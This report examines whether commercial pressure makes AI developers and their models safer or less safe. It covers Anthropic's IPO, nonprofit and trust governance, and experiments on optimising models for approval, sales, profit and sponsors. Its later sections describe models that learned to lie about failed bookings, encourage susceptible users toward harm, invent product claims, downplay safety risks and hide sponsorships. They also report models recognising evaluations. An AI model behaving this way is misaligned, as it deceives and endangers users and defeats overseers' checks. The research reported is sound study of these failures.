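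Some of the people who care most about the mission have since turned against Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". These reactions support the idea that staff judge an employer by its conduct. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, so losing a few safety researchers probably hurts it less than it would have in 2021.

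### Whether rivals have followed

Rival laboratories have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which is what a race to the top would produce. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that the laboratories may have been responding to the same regulatory pressure. Frameworks are also fairly cheap to copy. More convincing evidence would be a developer losing contracts to Anthropic over safety and then adding a costly safeguard to win them back.

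The companies' calls for coordination also count against the argument. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does. If customers rewarded caution strongly enough, Anthropic could profit from slowing down alone. NPR reported that in November 2026 Altman described the competition as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing.

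The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing. This is to the company's credit, but it is poor evidence that the market rewards restraint, because Anthropic delayed despite that demand.

### Who sees the harm and who bears it

Customers put the most pressure on a developer to prevent harm when they can see the harm and bear the loss themselves. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, the company knows within hours, bears the loss and can switch suppliers out of self-interest alone.

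Anthropic's privacy terms show how business customers differ from consumers. In August 2025, the company announced that people on its consumer plans could choose whether their chats were used to train its models. For existing users, the choice was set to "On" by default, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Business, government and education customers were exempt. A company's lawyers will read the terms and object if its trade secrets might end up in training data, while most consumers will click through the pop-up.

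Consumers may also like a product that harms them, for example by flattering them, so their satisfaction doesn't show that it is good for them. How a company charges affects its incentive to offer such a product. A company that charges a flat monthly fee needs users to renew but earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation, whereas advertising rewards the engagement that Hitzig worried about when she left OpenAI.

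On this point, Anthropic's revenue looks safer than revenue that comes mainly from a consumer chatbot. PitchBook (2026) put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at 80%. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that $3.8 billion of the company's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion came from customers who paid by use, and $789 million from subscriptions. The split between usage and subscriptions is only a rough guide to the enterprise share, because businesses buy subscriptions too.

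The two-firm example illustrates how much the mix of business and consumer buyers could matter. Suppose only one firm skips testing. Business buyers notice and give it only 45% of their spending, while consumers don't notice and give it 70% of theirs because it releases earlier. If businesses account for 80% of the market, the firm gets 50% of all spending, and testing pays when s, the share of the harm it bears, is above 0.125. If businesses account for 20%, the firm gets 65%, and s has to be above 0.5. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm would therefore test in the first market but not in the second.

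Real business customers are less reliable than that. Most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from companies that built its models into their own products, according to Big Technology. Some of those products have their own users. If a start-up uses Claude to run a companion chatbot, Anthropic records a business sale, but the person who may become dependent on the chatbot is a consumer. An employer that screens job applicants with a model is also a business customer, and the applicants it wrongly rejects can seldom show the employer its mistake.

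Sometimes a customer wants a use that the developer prohibits. Anthropic told investors that its ban on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance had cost it revenue, Freedom Bunker reports. After the company took that position publicly in February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. People disagree about whether such uses are harmful, but here the customer punished the developer for refusing to allow them.

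Even a careful buyer that would bear the harm itself may be unable to tell which developer tested its models better. Customers notice a flaw when it causes a failure, and a model with a dangerous flaw may work well for months before that happens. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe. Its customers have far less access to the models than it does.

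## Can ownership structure protect a public purpose, or does it take outside law?

Customers often can't see or don't bear the harm a model does, so someone else has to turn down profitable sales that would cause it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped that a board or trust with no stake in the profits would do this. Defenders of that idea can point to breweries, newspapers and hospitals that nonprofits have long run. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until its failed attempt to dismiss Altman, concluded from the experience that governments have to intervene.

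### Why a ban on paying out profit can earn trust

Henry Hansmann proposed the leading economic theory of nonprofit business in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. Hansmann thought this ban was valuable where buyers can't check what they are paying for, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and famine relief abroad, which the donor never sees.

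Suppose a woman pays for her father's place in a nursing home, and he is too ill to tell her how the staff treat him. The owner of a for-profit home can save $500 a month by cutting the night staff, and he keeps the money. The director of a nonprofit home could make the same cut, but she can't take the $500 as a dividend, so she has less reason to. The daughter may choose the nonprofit home for that reason, without inspecting either.

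The director could get around the ban by raising her own salary, and scholars have disputed the theory for decades. Ira Mark Ellman argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) that contract failure applies to donors but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain by cheating is a mistake. The nonprofit director gains less from cutting the night staff, but she may also lose less if the home's reputation collapses, because she doesn't own it.

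Hwang and Lund (2025) raise a different difficulty in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Nonprofits also control successful makers of beer, sweets and furniture, even though customers can judge a beer for themselves.

Even if Hansmann was right about nursing homes, his theory gives today's AI companies little support, because the ban on distributing profits doesn't apply to their businesses. It applies to the OpenAI Foundation, but OpenAI Group can pay its shareholders. If a harmful product had added $100 million to the Group's value just after the recapitalisation, the Foundation's 26% stake would have gained $26 million for charitable purposes, while Microsoft, staff and other investors would have gained $74 million to keep. Anthropic's shareholders can keep their gains too.

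Contract failure is also a theory about buyers, so it does not cover harm to third parties. A swindler who pays for convincing letters to pensioners gets what he ordered, and the pensioners have no contract with the seller.

### The lawyers' case for Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's advisers relied instead on separating control from profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains the reasoning behind the arrangement, which the three helped draft as the company's outside counsel.

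Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that no laws or norms yet restrained its developers as they do the developers of other powerful technologies. The founders also wanted commercial success, so the company's structure had to let investors make money. Its status as a public benefit corporation already allowed directors to put the mission first, and the lawyers designed the trust to influence who those directors would be. Trustees lose nothing when the share price falls, so they can support directors who are willing to delay a lucrative release.

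Trustees with no owners above them could become complacent or eccentric, so the lawyers added checks. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues describe as a failsafe that protects stockholders. This power is also the obvious weakness, because stockholders will most want to use it when the trustees are costing them the most money. To counter this, the lawyers made the required majority grow over time, as the technology becomes more powerful.

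They write that Anthropic sees the trust as a "modest experiment". That description is fair, though they are hardly neutral judges of their own design. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, describes the central risk in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says that choosing five people for decisions of this size is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

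Hwang and Lund offer a reason to think the gamble might succeed. A nonprofit enterprise has no shareholders with the power to replace self-serving managers, so economists would expect it to be badly run. They argue that a purpose people believe in can partly make up for the lack of such shareholders by giving managers a goal, motivating staff who care about it, and giving people around the company a standard to hold the managers to. They count Anthropic as an example, alongside Carlsberg, the Guardian and Rolex.

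The theory depends on employees caring more about the purpose than about the share price, and AI companies differ from a newspaper in this respect. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff joined the campaign to bring him back. Perrigo (2024), in *Helen Toner*, notes that their equity appeared to be at risk of losing most or all of its value. Many of them may also have believed that the board was wrecking the mission. Either motive would have led them to support his return, so nobody can tell from the outcome how much the purpose influenced them.

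### What foundation-owned companies in Denmark show

Denmark is a good place to look for evidence because enterprise foundations, nonprofits that own businesses, control many of its large companies. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that the country's roughly 1,400 enterprise foundations account for 5–10% of its economic activity, more than 70% of its stock-market value and about half of its research and development.

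*The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports that companies owned by foundations perform as well as those with ordinary investors. This challenges the view that a business needs profit-seeking owners to do well.

Their explanation is less encouraging for people who want a foundation to restrain a business. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how clearly each foundation's board was separated from the company's management. Companies with more separation did better financially. They concluded that distance led the foundation's directors to view the company much as outside owners would, focusing on its profitability. A foundation can evidently behave like a good investor, but OpenAI and Anthropic promised to serve a public purpose.

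*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) studied time horizons and found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) examined outcomes closer to social benefit. It found that foundation ownership was associated with a better reputation and with better pay and steadier jobs for employees.

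Patience and decent treatment of staff are worth having, but neither shows whether a foundation-owned company would turn down a profitable product because it hurts outsiders. A company can also survive for a century while selling something harmful. Carlsberg's foundation, for example, spends its dividends on basic research. The public benefits from how the foundation spends the money, and would benefit just as much if the brewer earned the same dividends from heavy drinkers. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation could fund excellent medical research with the proceeds of a chatbot that makes people dependent.

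An organization's survival matters more directly when the public needs its service to continue. Hwang and Lund cite a 2025 working paper by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios on American hospitals, which found that 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year and that the rate for nonprofits was 0.7 percentage points lower. A town benefits from keeping its hospital, but it is much less clear that the public benefits when a particular AI developer outlasts its rivals.

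There are also reasons to doubt that the foundations caused the results. Founders are more likely to hand a company to a foundation if the company is already profitable and stable, and such a company would probably have lasted longer anyway. The Danish firms also borrow little, and a business that can fund its growth from its own earnings rarely has to accept outsiders' terms. Anthropic and OpenAI need too much outside capital to imitate those finances, however they arrange voting control.

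### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's is a closer precedent because its independent board existed to defend a social mission against an owner that wanted profit. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement left the board in place with primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever took charge of finance and operations. Unilever could not choose most of the board's members.

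For two decades the arrangement mostly held. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The decision brought Unilever political anger and divestment by several American states, a reaction far out of proportion to the sales involved. In June 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling in the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

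The independent board sued to block the deal. In August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to do so while the case continued, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing its statements about Gaza. In 2025 it added a claim that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, over the company's activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

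Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, and it introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms that ruled out her and other long-serving members. Magnum presented the changes as good governance, and term limits are common on company boards, but here the owner imposed them on the people who had been suing its former parent.

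People disagree about whether the 2021 boycott was right, but the case's relevance here does not depend on the answer. The board had a written contract, a clear remit and the money to litigate, yet it could not enforce an expensive decision. It did achieve publicity and delay. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger position in one respect, because they elect directors of the company itself, while the Ben & Jerry's board had no say over who ran Unilever. On the other hand, the stakes at Ben & Jerry's were tiny, and Unilever fought the board even though it could easily have absorbed the lost sales.

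### Toner and McCauley's argument

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable" (quoted by Perrigo), even when everyone means well, and especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives. The Decoder reports that they also objected that OpenAI had neither explained how a law firm's review came to clear Altman nor shared the report inside or outside the company. They also pointed to the safety experts who had left since his return.

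Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told the US Senate that September that the launch date determines how much safety work staff at some AI companies can do before a release. Rivals and investors care about this date, and there is still no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is or how much testing is enough. Toner said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

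A board also needs to know what the company is doing. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Voting rights could not have helped her stop a launch she didn't know about. Above all, she wants companies to disclose their decisions and risks, and independent auditors to check whether the companies do what they claim.

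Perrigo reports that OpenAI's new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers rejected her claims about events at the company and said an independent review had found that Altman did not act improperly. According to Stokel-Walker, that review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If so, the episode was not a simple contest between safety and profit, and it is weaker evidence for the Economist article than it first appears.

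It is still evidence, because a board that can't dismiss a chief executive it distrusts will find it hard to overrule him about anything. But the directors may also have failed because they gave almost no public explanation for the dismissal. In Perrigo's account, Altman's allies gained momentum during that silence. A board that had published its reasons on the first day might have kept more of the staff on its side. A single failed attempt that was badly explained cannot show that every such attempt would fail.

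In November 2026, Toner said on The Verge's podcast that she would of course vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she said that people are in poor shape if their hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that include more people and more points of view.

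That remark is compatible with a trust as well as with regulation, because a trust also avoids relying on one person. Frazier's worry about the character of the trustees resembles Toner's worry about Altman, but it concerns five people instead of one. Toner's position in 2026 therefore leaves room for control bodies, provided that somebody outside the company can see what they do.

Outside law also has weaknesses. The companies Toner wants governments to restrain also lobby those governments, and she told Perrigo in 2024 that lobbying against AI rules had increased as the rules became more concrete. She was more hopeful after the 2026 elections. Infobae reports her view that industry money spent against candidates who favoured regulation had not worked very well, and that advisers in Congress understand AI better than people think. Regulators would also face the problem she described to the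 Senate, since they can't measure a model's danger any better than the companies can. They could at least require the companies to publish their test results, which makes it harder for a company to quietly let a launch date decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Surviving an expensive decision

The two sides partly agree. Anthropic's lawyers built the trust partly because outside law was missing, and Toner wants better structures as well as better laws. They disagree about what happens when the body that controls a company makes a decision that seriously harms the interests of its owners and staff.

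NPR estimated that Anthropic's employees held $232 billion of its equity after the listing, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $23 billion. The trust's supporters are reassured that the trustees would lose none of it, but the trustees don't train the models or own the data centres. If enough engineers left for a rival, the trustees could get their way and end up in charge of a much weaker company. Trustees who foresee this may choose directors who avoid confrontation, and the structure would then look stable from outside even though it had never restrained anyone.

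A middle position, set out in Lawfare, is to keep internal control bodies but make their members hard to remove and change their incentives, as American law does for the heads of independent agencies. Such protection would have helped Mittal, but it would have helped OpenAI's directors less in 2023, when they agreed to step down under pressure from employees and Microsoft.

A control body that refuses to give way may need a court to enforce the company's purpose, so the wording of that purpose matters. Musk sued OpenAI over a "founding agreement" to develop advanced AI for the public benefit "when applicable". ProMarket doubts that this was a contract and points out that, even if it was, the board would decide when the public benefit was applicable. Such vague wording leaves the decision to the people whose conduct is in question. A founder could write a stricter rule that a judge could easily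 apply, such as a ban on selling or licensing the company's technology to for-profit firms. But that ban would have ruled out much of the business that pays for OpenAI's computing, and precise rules cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw.

Someone also has to go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders who own enough shares can do this, but both might oppose enforcement. If the trustees gave in to investors and approved a dangerous release, the investors would be unlikely to sue, and the people endangered by the release would have no right to.

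A state attorney general can fill part of that gap when a charity is involved, but officials make mistakes. The state stopped the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company from selling its shares in the company. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in a 2008 article, which Hwang and Lund cite, that the intervention reduced both shareholder value and social welfare. An official who answers to local voters may be more willing to defend local jobs than a charity's purpose.

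Any enforcer, public or private, also has to find out that something has gone wrong. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's very hard to know how well a company is governed, because the law doesn't require companies to make much public. Under a private agreement, trustees can demand information from managers, but an attorney general or a shareholder may never learn of a decision they could challenge.

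## Does optimising for approval, sales or profit make models behave worse?

Commercial pressure can affect a model's behaviour directly, as well as through the people who run the company. Developers train a model by rewarding some answers over others, and the reward can be based on a user's approval or a customer's purchase. A business that uses a finished model can also instruct it to serve the business's aims, for example by favouring a sponsor. Researchers can test both in experiments, without a company's internal records.

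### How user ratings reward flattery

Chatbot users can often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Developers like to train models on these clicks because they are free and track customer satisfaction, which the company wants. But people often like answers that are wrong or bad for them. Suppose a man with a bad business plan asks a chatbot to assess it. If he rewards praise and marks down criticism, training on his clicks makes the model more likely to praise the next bad plan it is shown. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

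In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round, the new version held more conversations, and the users' ratings of these were used in the next round.

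In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool and tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it highly when it supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to give in.

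Those users all rewarded bad answers, but not all real users would. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They found that even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group has an effect. Suppose 2 in 100 users give encouragement a thumbs-up (+1) and caution a thumbs-down (−1), while the other 98 do the opposite. A model that is cautious with everyone averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and encourages only the 2 averages 1. The improvement from 0.96 to 1 is small, but nothing in the ratings counteracts it. The behaviour is also easy to miss, since a tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of including none of the susceptible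 ones.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

The experiment made targeting easier than it would be in practice. It gave the susceptible users background details implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Real people reveal less about themselves in a single message, though they may reveal much more over months of use.

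### Whether people want to be flattered

User ratings can be an unsafe guide to model behaviour because people often like flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) summarises research, including work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems agree with users far more than other people do, even when the user describes deceiving or manipulating somebody. Where users prefer this validation, it makes them less willing to repair a relationship or act for other people's benefit. Some of the harm then falls on people who can't rate the response, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

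Not all users like this flattery, however. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025. Many posters found the praise irritating and wanted the model to just answer. Some tested it by submitting ideas they knew to be bad, or compared its responses with those of rival chatbots. But people who were isolated, traumatised or struggling with their mental health often sought out affirming answers and said these helped. The researchers conclude that removing the behaviour entirely may be a mistake.

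The posts came from a search for words related to flattery, so the sample can't show what share of all users prefer it. It does suggest that the people who complain and the people who want affirmation are different groups. If so, a developer that averages everybody's ratings will lose information about the users most at risk.

### Training models to win customers and voters

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a commercial target other than approval, which was success against a competitor. Two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, each of whom read two competing messages and picked one.

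El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler method, they trained the model on the message in each pair that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In the second, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and articles, using GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

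The best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could make a product more attractive without anyone catching it. In one example, the untrained model's pitch left out the material of a watch case. After training on the audience's comments, the model's pitch described soft, flexible silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Whenever such a pitch won, training made similar pitches more likely, even though the model's instructions were to stay truthful.

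The 6.3% and 14.0% figures come from different training methods. Under the simpler method, Llama won 56.3% of its contests, 6.3 points more than the 50% expected between equals. Under the second method, it won 55.9%, and the share of its pitches that misled customers rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two of those checks, the trained and untrained versions both scored 2.54%, so the 14.0% figure is weak evidence because the entire rise comes from the remaining check.

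The table shows results for the second training method only, so that each gain stands beside the harm from the same run.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
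| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The most worrying result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. Some of it was subtle, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience doesn't always require falsehood. In elections, populist language rose from 23% to 25% of Llama's statements and from 27% to 30% of Qwen's. El and Zou count this as misalignment because such language tends to oversimplify issues and set groups against each other, though plenty of voters would disagree that populism is harmful.

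The researchers describe the pattern as a bargain in which models become more competitive but less aligned. Their own figures suggest that the misalignment was mostly unnecessary for the gain in sales. Even if every one of Llama's extra misleading pitches had turned an even contest into a certain win, its win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, and it actually rose by 5.9. Nearly all the extra sales must therefore have come from something else, such as better writing. A seller with a reason to look for the misleading pitches could probably have discarded them and kept most of the gain.

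The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with bare demographic profiles, misleading pitches still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under the second method and increased in all three checks. This result supports the claim about sales better than the headline figure does.

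Real people also favoured the trained Llama's pitches, saying in 520 of 925 comparisons that its version would make them more likely to buy. But they weren't spending money, and a customer who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

### What companies actually train on

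These experiments show that training a model to win approval or sales can make it behave harmfully without being told to. El and Zou's later results support Williams and colleagues' general finding with a different training method, but El and Zou did not test whether a model singles out susceptible people. Neither team examined how companies train the models they sell.

Some companies probably use similar signals. Williams and colleagues cite published accounts of developers retraining chatbots on data from real users. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, which showed that a leading developer can release a sycophantic model by mistake. But a large developer combines many rewards and tests, whereas each experiment optimised for a single target. A small weight on user ratings might do no harm if other training strongly rewards accuracy, or it might harm a small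 group of users in ways that standard tests miss.

Both experiments retrained models with about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Today's leading models are much more capable, which adds to the uncertainty. A more capable model might be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear, but it might also have had much more safety training. Outsiders could learn more from one developer's records than from another simulation, particularly if the developer had trained two versions of the same model, one with user ratings and one without, and compared how they treated vulnerable users.

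### Telling a model to maximise profit

A business can give a model a commercial aim without retraining it by writing that aim into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) examined what happens when those instructions name profit as the goal.

In So's experiment, eight models played a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing a possible safety problem and an expert's reassurance about it. In the first document, workplace incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that four was below the threshold for telling the board. In the second, there was a cluster of near-accidents on the night shift, which a manager attributed to a good reporting culture there. In the third, a bathroom cleaner was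 on the boundary between two hazard categories, and the regulatory manager favoured the milder label.

Some runs had no stated objective. In others, the instructions added that the model's "primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability", and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. A further version spelled out the consequences of both mistakes. The experiment repeated every combination 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. Three models judged whether each answer had accepted the reassurance or challenged it. One of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models tested.

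The profit objective made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassurance, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The version that spelled out the consequences of both mistakes raised acceptance by 5.4 points, and the share that recommended telling the board was 66.0%. With the profit objective, models also rated the same facts as less severe and more often called a risk "low", which they almost never did without it.

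Their written reasoning gives some idea of how this happened. The models mentioned the risk in over 99% of their reasoning, so they had not overlooked it. Without the profit objective, they argued in 56% of their reasoning that acting on the risk would save money, for example because an accident would cost more than an investigation. With the objective, that share fell to 46%, and the share in which they used money as a reason to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. Williams and colleagues had seen something similar in their retrained models, which wrote reasoning that justified whatever the ratings had rewarded. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model produced an answer, and So's main results don't depend on it.

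The effect varied between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became about 21 points more likely to accept the reassurance, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini moved by more than 15. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. The experiment can't explain the difference, but it shows that the same profit objective doesn't always make a model more permissive. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

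The effect also disappeared when the danger was plain. Every model raised the alarm about something like an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever its objective. The 6.8-point shift comes from close calls that So chose, in which a competent reviewer could reasonably go either way, so accepting the reassurance was not necessarily a mistake. The shift still matters if a company uses the same model to screen thousands of reports, because the board will see fewer of the ones that turn out to be serious.

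Another set of trials tested whether profit itself was responsible. These trials removed the warnings about raising too much or too little and gave four of the models different objectives. An instruction to pursue safety alone had almost no effect (+0.6 points), which rules out that any added objective makes models more permissive. Profit alone added 8.3 points, efficiency and growth each added 9.7, and "sound business judgment" added 7.2. Instructions to pursue reasonable diligence, alignment with stakeholders, or profit and safety together each added between 6 and 6.5 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

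So treats these as variations on a profit-serving aim. That seems a stretch for an instruction about stakeholders, and the results fit equally well with a broader explanation, that any language prompting the model to reason like a manager makes it more likely to accept a colleague's reassurance. Whichever explanation is right, softening the objective didn't clearly help. If a company copied the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation into its system prompt, the model might accept such reassurance about as readily as if the prompt had asked for profit alone.

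### When a sponsor pays for the recommendation

The instructions in So's study never mentioned playing down a risk. Advertising creates a more direct conflict, because the instructions ask the model to favour whoever is paying. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up a travel assistant whose system prompt encouraged but did not strictly order it to favour certain airlines. For a user who wanted a flight, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at little more than half the price.

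Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of the time to poorer users.

In a second test, the user had already chosen a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. The models misled users mainly by leaving things out. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive sponsored flight,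 but it left out the sponsorship in about 98% of the cases where it mentioned that flight.

Some of this arguably isn't bad behaviour. A travel agent may promote the airlines that pay the best commission, and a model that follows a business customer's instructions is doing part of its job. Hiding the payment is harder to defend, because a user who knows about it can discount the advice. Wu and colleagues point out that failing to disclose the payment could break American rules on deceptive advertising.

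The models did not carefully maximise profit either. Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the fare, and most models responded to it less consistently than to what the user could afford. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model seems to have followed a cue to favour sponsors without weighing how much the company would earn.

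Maier and colleagues ran the tests on ten newer or smaller open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. The researchers then added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

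The table may have contributed less than the title suggests, because the request also told the model how to choose. A similar request for the cheapest acceptable flight, without any table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Users can evidently override a sponsor when they know what they want and say so. But someone looking for a good lawyer or a suitable school can't choose on price alone, and most people would not think to add such a request.

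Instructions from the company running the assistant were less effective. When Maier and colleagues changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make it serve only the customer, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of instruction often made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, the opposite of what was intended. Even a sincere promise to put users first therefore needs testing on the particular model.

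Maier and colleagues also found that these percentages vary widely depending on which model grades the answers. One grader counted 47% of the replies as sponsored recommendations, while another counted 71% of the same replies. For hidden sponsorship, the figures ranged from 5% to 34%. The effect of the short request appeared with every grader, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

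The most troubling result came from a test in which the user was in financial distress and the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such a loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against borrowing would also have counted. A check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. Wu and colleagues reported 71% for the newer GPT-5.1. Nobody tested the short request here, and it would not be much use to someone who needs cash urgently and is looking for any offer.

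### Who pays for the advertising

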